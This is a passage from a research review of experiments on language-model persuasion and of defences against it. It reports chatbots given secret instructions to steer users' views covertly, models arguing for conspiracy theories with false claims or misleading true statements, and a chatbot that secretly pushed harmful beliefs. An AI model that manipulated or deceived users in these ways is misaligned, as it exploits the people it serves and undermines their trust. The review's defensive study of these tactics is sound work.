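Age may affect resistance to persuasion, but the direction is unclear. When Costello and colleagues used a causal forest to rank possible moderators, age came first in their first experiment and third in their second. It was also the most important moderator in the Polish election experiment. But it had no consistent effect in the conspiracy study's regression. In Talk2AI, older people were more convinced of their initial arguments and found the model more human, but age was not a key predictor of opinion change.

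These rankings show how much a forest used a variable, and they can favour variables with many possible values, such as age. The relationship between age and persuasion may also be curved. Penny Visser and Jon Krosnick reported in 1998 that people's attitudes were easier to change in early and late adulthood than in middle age. A straight-line regression could find no effect in such a pattern. Researchers can check for a curve by adding age squared, and its interaction with treatment, to the regression.

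In the conspiracy experiments, education, familiarity with generative AI and frequency of use did not consistently change the effect, and the samples were large enough to make big differences unlikely. In *Personalized to Persuade*, frequent users of AI trusted the chatbot more and people who knew more about AI trusted its competence less, but knowledge of AI didn't predict how much people's confidence in experts changed. Fan and colleagues also found that knowledge of AI didn't predict persuasion, even though a lesson that increased this knowledge made people harder to persuade. The lesson may have taught something that the questionnaire didn't measure.

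## Choosing where to aim defences

Defences against manipulation by a language model can target susceptible people, risky situations or the model itself. Known traits predict persuasion too weakly to identify most of the people who need help, so it usually makes sense to start with the model or the situation. The most likely exception is when severe harm falls mainly on a few people. Several defences reduce persuasion a lot, but researchers have mostly not checked whether they also make people less willing to accept the truth.

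### How many people a trait can find

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, each standard deviation (SD) lower in need for cognition went with a 3.9 percentage point (pp) higher chance of switching to the model's answer. Suppose that a model persuades half of all people, that this relationship is a straight line, and that need for cognition follows a bell curve. The average person in the lowest quarter is then 1.27 SDs below the mean, so the model persuades this share of the quarter:

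50% + 1.27 × 3.9 pp = 54.95%, or about 55%

The quarter's share of all the people the model persuades is:

0.25 × 54.95% / 50% ≈ 27%

A perfect defence for this quarter alone would therefore miss about 73% of the people the model persuades. Defending a random quarter would miss 75%, so using the questionnaire is barely better than choosing people at random.

The table shows how much a stronger trait would help. The second row is invented, and the last row describes a perfect test.

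| Change in persuasion per SD | Share of the lowest quarter persuaded | Quarter's share of all persuaded people | Missed by a perfect defence for that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 pp | 55% | 27% | 73% |
| 10 pp | 63% | 31% | 69% |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When the model persuades half the population, even a perfect test that picks out a quarter of people misses half of those persuaded. The calculation also implies that a defence that cuts persuasion by more than about 27% for everyone prevents more of it than a flawless defence for only the lowest-scoring quarter.

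Combining many characteristics works somewhat better. Costello and colleagues did this with all four of their experiments in which models argued for or against conspiracy theories. They estimated each person's "swing", the difference in belief change between hearing a case for the theory and hearing one against it. The swing was 39.1 points in the most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 points in the least movable. If the two middle quarters are evenly spaced between these, the most movable quarter accounts for only about 35% of all the movement.

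Trust in AI was one of the strongest predictors, with each standard deviation of trust adding 5.4 points to the swing. Costello and colleagues report that trusting people moved more readily in both directions, which is better evidence than the earlier studies provide that distrust makes people resist falsehoods as well as corrections. The swing was 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation of AI use, so defences aimed at heavy users on the assumption that they are the most vulnerable would protect the wrong people.

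There is no obviously safe group to leave out either, since even the least affected subgroup in the 2024 conspiracy study changed its beliefs.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Nearly all the evidence about traits comes from experiments that put people into a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

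Researchers built an assistant with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

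Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote. Covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point in that vote, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Covert persuasion had two problems. First, the subject rarely came up. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers tried, partway through, to steer everyone toward economic topics with a daily news story and suggested questions. Second, the message was weak. Even among people who received an argument for the assistant's assigned side, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD. The sentences about basic income came to about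 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Velez and colleagues preregistered 17 subgroups. Effects were larger among the heaviest early users of the platform and among people who reported moderate use of AI before the study, but they couldn't statistically distinguish most subgroups. People who trusted the platform moved by 0.060 SD and people who didn't moved by 0.021, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The strength of people's initial opinions had no detectable effect on covert persuasion.

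These results provide little evidence on whether traits matter. The average effect had a standard error of 0.018 SD, so the difference in effect between two equal-sized subgroups would have a standard error of about 0.036 SD. That difference would have to be around 0.10 SD, or three times the average effect, to be detected reliably.

The experiment matters more for how to read the laboratory findings. Laboratory studies measure how far people move once a persuasive conversation happens, but the harm outside the laboratory also depends on how often one happens:

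expected movement = chance of a persuasive conversation × movement per conversation

Suppose one person moves 6 points in a conversation with a chatbot and has a 30% chance of having one, while another moves 10 points and has a 10% chance. The first is more resistant in the laboratory but has the larger expected shift, 1.8 points compared with 1. Velez and colleagues suggest that the people who raise politics with chatbots are probably those who follow politics most closely, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change. If so, many of the people whom laboratory studies identify as susceptible may never have such a conversation.

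The formula is only a rough guide, because more exposure doesn't always mean more persuasion. People whose earlier conversations suggested many chances to bring up basic income heard more than twice as many arguments as people whose conversations suggested few, but their views shifted no more.

A pilot on the same platform shows how much the situation can matter. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion on basic income. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and no longer significant after about nine weeks. The persuasion was covert in both cases, but the pilot's participants had come to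 talk about the subject.

Defenders should therefore worry most about conversations in which people ask a model for advice on a decision and then act on it. Doubt about a particular answer is another warning sign. An interface could respond when a user says they are unsure, without knowing anything about their personality.

The experiment covered only one issue, which most Americans rarely think about. The instructions were also deliberately restrained, and participants knew they might see persuasive material. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch. Even the restrained version made people rate the assistant as more biased and left them less willing to keep using it.

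### Lessons and warnings before the conversation

The simplest defence is a short warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) without significantly lowering trust in AI generally. By the earlier benchmark, that is a larger reduction than would come from perfectly protecting the quarter of people lowest in need for cognition. The comparison is loose, because the warning's effect is measured in average opinion change and the benchmark in the number of people persuaded.

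The experiments used contested political questions with good arguments on both sides, so they can't show whether the warning would also make people reject an accurate correction. Warnings did make people reject accurate corrections in the bias-warning experiment described earlier.

LLMimic, the interactive tutorial that Fan and colleagues tested, takes about 15 minutes. The user plays a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a sentence, then imitate example answers, and finally choose between two acceptable answers by picking the one that would earn the higher reward. Along the way, they produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

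Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 people to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then dealt with one of three agents built on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no stated cause, and a third helped book a hotel while promoting "featured" options. The payments were imaginary, but the researchers told participants to treat them as real.

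The tutorial lowered an agent's odds of success by 42%, which would reduce a person's chance of giving in from 50% to about 37%. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.045), and the confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65%. Participants met the agent soon after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show how long any protection lasts.

Lower trust can't easily explain the benefit, because trust fell by a similar amount in both groups. But the tutorial doesn't seem to have improved discernment, because success rates fell for the charity's agent as well as for the agent with no cause. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this but point to some hopeful signs. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the other agent ($43 compared with $61). These averages are a weak test of discernment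 because they leave out everyone who refused.

People who had done the tutorial also rated the hotel agent as more truthful. Fan and colleagues find this encouraging because they class the hotel scenario as ethical. It could equally be a bad sign, because the agent steered people toward particular hotels, partly with one-sided information and claims of scarcity.

The analysis adjusted for education, prior trust in AI and experience with AI but included no interaction between the tutorial and any trait, so it can't show whether the tutorial works better for some people than for others.

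### Alerts during the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, which uses a second model to check a chatbot's messages for flattery, bias toward a brand and other manipulative tactics. When it detects one, a cartoon dog barks and names the suspected tactic. The researchers compared two kinds of alert with two kinds of prebunking, which means explaining manipulative tactics to people in advance. The 30 people in each group did the trip-planning and research tasks described earlier.

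| Group | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No defence | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert was significantly better than no defence. It cut compliance by 18 percentage points, or a quarter. Half of the people with no defence chose the more expensive, worse-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable alerts.

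Both prebunking briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points. The differences narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073), which is unsurprising with 30 people per group, so the result doesn't show that prebunking failed. The experiment also can't establish that requiring a reply makes alerts worse, because the two kinds of alert didn't differ significantly.

The alerts changed what people did but didn't make them better at identifying manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and no defence significantly increased flagging. The alerts may have just made people pause. They may also have made people warier of everything the chatbot suggested, especially since about a third of the dismissable alerts appeared on messages the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. The tasks included ordinary choices as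 well as steered ones, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues could check whether people who saw alerts also rejected more harmless suggestions.

Trust in AI afterwards didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more of the manipulative messages, but were about as likely as others to follow the suggestions. These correlations pool all five groups, so they don't show whom the alerts helped most, and groups of 30 would be far too small to show this if analysed separately.

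More detailed alerts had a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money while it secretly pushed them toward a harmful belief. After its third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, for that group, labels marked the chatbot's manipulative replies, and participants could click to see the tactic and the likely motive behind it. Belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points without the labels and by 3.3 points with them.

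The labels came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. Smith and colleagues first tried a classifier that read only the text, but its labels matched the human judges' labels hardly more often than chance, and the judges agreed with each other only moderately. A real defence wouldn't have access to the plans of a fraudster's chatbot, so the 78% reduction is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

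The labels made people think worse of this chatbot, which was appropriate. General trust in AI fell in both groups, probably because everyone eventually learned that the chatbot had manipulated them. The belief that AI assistants have users' interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the labels.

Every chatbot in this experiment was manipulative, so the experiment couldn't test whether users can tell good advice from bad. A future experiment could include an honest adviser and show some of its users false alerts. If those users rejected good advice as often as users of the manipulative chatbots rejected bad advice, the alerts would only be making people more suspicious of advice in general.

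### Restricting the model to accurate claims

A defence aimed at the model doesn't require anyone to become more suspicious. In their third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The table compares the 818 people in that experiment with the 814 in the previous one, where the same model was allowed to lie. Because nearly all the theories were false, discernment here means how far beliefs moved when the model argued against a theory, minus how far they moved when it argued for one.

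| Instructions | Movement when arguing for the theory | Movement when arguing against it | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| Accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |

The instruction cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by more than 60% and left debunking about as effective as before. Average discernment rose by more than 5 points, although nobody had taught the participants anything. These comparisons are between separate samples, but the third experiment measured the gap between promotion and debunking by assigning participants at random.

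Part of the improvement came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, in which the model often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When the model did as instructed, it kept 64% of its original power to promote conspiracy theories. It did this mainly by paltering, or misleading people with true statements, such as mentioning that a government once ran a secret programme but leaving out that the programme had nothing to do with the theory.

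An instruction like this protects people only if the model's operator wants it there. Developers can build in something similar, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.2, which rarely promoted a conspiracy theory even when allowed to invent evidence. People assigned to hear its case for a theory ended up believing the theory 14 points less. When the other three models in the fourth experiment promoted a theory, between 41% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 89% (Gemini 3 Pro) of their claims were false. Newer models have since replaced all four, so defenders should test the models people use now.

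The analysis of traits pooled all four experiments, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy instruction protected some people more than others. That gap matters less than it would for a lesson or a warning, because the instruction applies to everyone who uses the model, including people who would ignore a warning.

Correcting people afterwards can also work, but someone has to know who heard the false claims. When a second conversation rebutted those claims, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending lower than it had started in both.

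### For and against targeting people

The argument for aiming a defence at particular people is strongest when the defence is expensive and the harm is rare and severe. A bank, for example, can't phone every customer before every payment. Suppose a chatbot could talk 200 of every 10,000 people into handing over their savings, and a questionnaire could identify a group of 2,500 that included 125 of those 200. A perfect defence for that group would prevent 62.5% of the losses, compared with 50% for a warning that worked half the time for everyone.

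The example depends on a questionnaire that identifies people whose risk is five times everyone else's (5% compared with 1%). None of the traits tested with language models predicts a difference nearly that large. Also, most of the experiments measured opinions or low-stakes choices, and the people who change their minds most on a policy question may not be the ones who would lose their savings.

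Even this imaginary questionnaire would mostly flag people who didn't need help, because 2,375 of the 2,500 it flagged would have kept their money anyway. That is acceptable if the defence is a friendly phone call, but not if it is a block on their payments. Telling people they tested as gullible could also humiliate them or lead them to avoid the service. People who tested as resistant might become careless, even though 75 of the 200 victims would come from this group.

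A list of susceptible people is also useful to a manipulator, especially if it predicts well. In the first calculation, a list based on need for cognition would raise a manipulator's success rate only from 50% to 55%. The imaginary list of fraud victims would raise it from 2% to 5%. A defender would need to guard such a list about as carefully as the bank details.

Offering everyone strong, optional protection can avoid these problems. For example, a customer could ask for a one-day delay on large payments without anyone scoring their personality. Some of the people most at risk won't sign up, but a voluntary scheme creates no secret profile and doesn't depend on an unreliable test.

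### The groups named in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only when the aim or effect is to seriously distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

These groups overlap very little with the traits that psychologists have studied. Age had no reliable association with susceptibility in the pooled conspiracy experiments, and earlier findings conflict. Education, which is related to economic situation, made people only modestly more resistant. Disability doesn't appear among the moderators in the main experiments. The final rule omits need for cognition, open-mindedness and trust in AI, although an earlier draft covered "known or predicted personality traits", which would have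 included at least some of them.

The mismatch is partly reasonable, because the law is meant to prevent harm, while the experiments mostly measure how much people change their minds. Someone deep in debt may be no easier to persuade than anyone else but have far more to lose from a bad loan. Elsewhere the Act links vulnerability to dependence, for example among people who rely on public benefits and migrants awaiting an official decision, according to a post published by Oxford University Press (2024). A personality questionnaire wouldn't detect this kind of dependence, because it comes from a person's situation.

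The legal scholars Galli and Novelli argue that the Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait or state of certain people and overlooks that everyone is vulnerable when dealing with AI, to a degree that depends on the system's design. They propose reading "specific social situation" broadly enough to cover this wider vulnerability. The persuasion experiments support their general point. Changing GPT-4o's instructions altered its power to mislead by 7 points, more than the 5.4 points associated with a one-SD difference in trust in AI.

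The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a separate ban, in Article 5(1)(a), also protects people outside the named groups. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. Both bans apply to those who supply or use the system, so neither requires anyone to test the public for susceptibility.

### A procedure for choosing a defence

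The steps below use a bank that is worried about chatbots talking its customers into fraudulent payments. The figures are invented.

1. **Choose the outcome.** The bank should count fraudulent payments, not customers' opinions about fraud, because conversations that change opinions most aren't necessarily the ones that change actions.

2. **Fix any model you control.** The bank can restrict its own assistant to accurate claims. To test the restriction, it should instruct the assistant to argue for both good and bad financial products and measure how far people move toward each. It should also look for true statements that mislead. None of this affects a fraudster's chatbot, so the bank needs the remaining steps as well.

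3. **Find the risky moment.** The bank can't see its customers' conversations with a fraudster, but it can see a first payment to a new account. A defence there reaches people who are about to act and leaves everyone else alone.

4. **Test a light defence on everyone at that moment.** The bank could show a dismissable alert to a random half of the customers who make such payments, and count the genuine payments that people abandon as well as the fraudulent ones. If the alert stops 40 frauds of £2,000 each and disrupts 300 genuine payments at a cost of £20 each, it saves £80,000 and costs £6,000. If it stops only two frauds, it does more harm than good.

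5. **Tell people how earlier advice turned out.** Feedback helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues rely less on inaccurate advisers, so the bank could tell customers which of the payments they had queried proved to be fraudulent.

6. **Target people only if serious harm remains and is concentrated.** The bank should estimate what share of the remaining losses falls on the group it can identify, then multiply that by the share of those losses the extra defence would prevent. If the group suffers 60% of the losses and the defence prevents half of them, the total falls by 30%. The bank should compare this with what the same money would achieve for all customers. A previous fraud may be a better guide to risk than a personality score, and an offer of help is better than a restriction.

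7. **Repeat the test when the models change.** Several of these defences faced only GPT-4o or another model that newer ones have overtaken. The bank should rerun step 4 with a current model playing the fraudster, and check again some months later whether customers have started to dismiss the alert without reading it.
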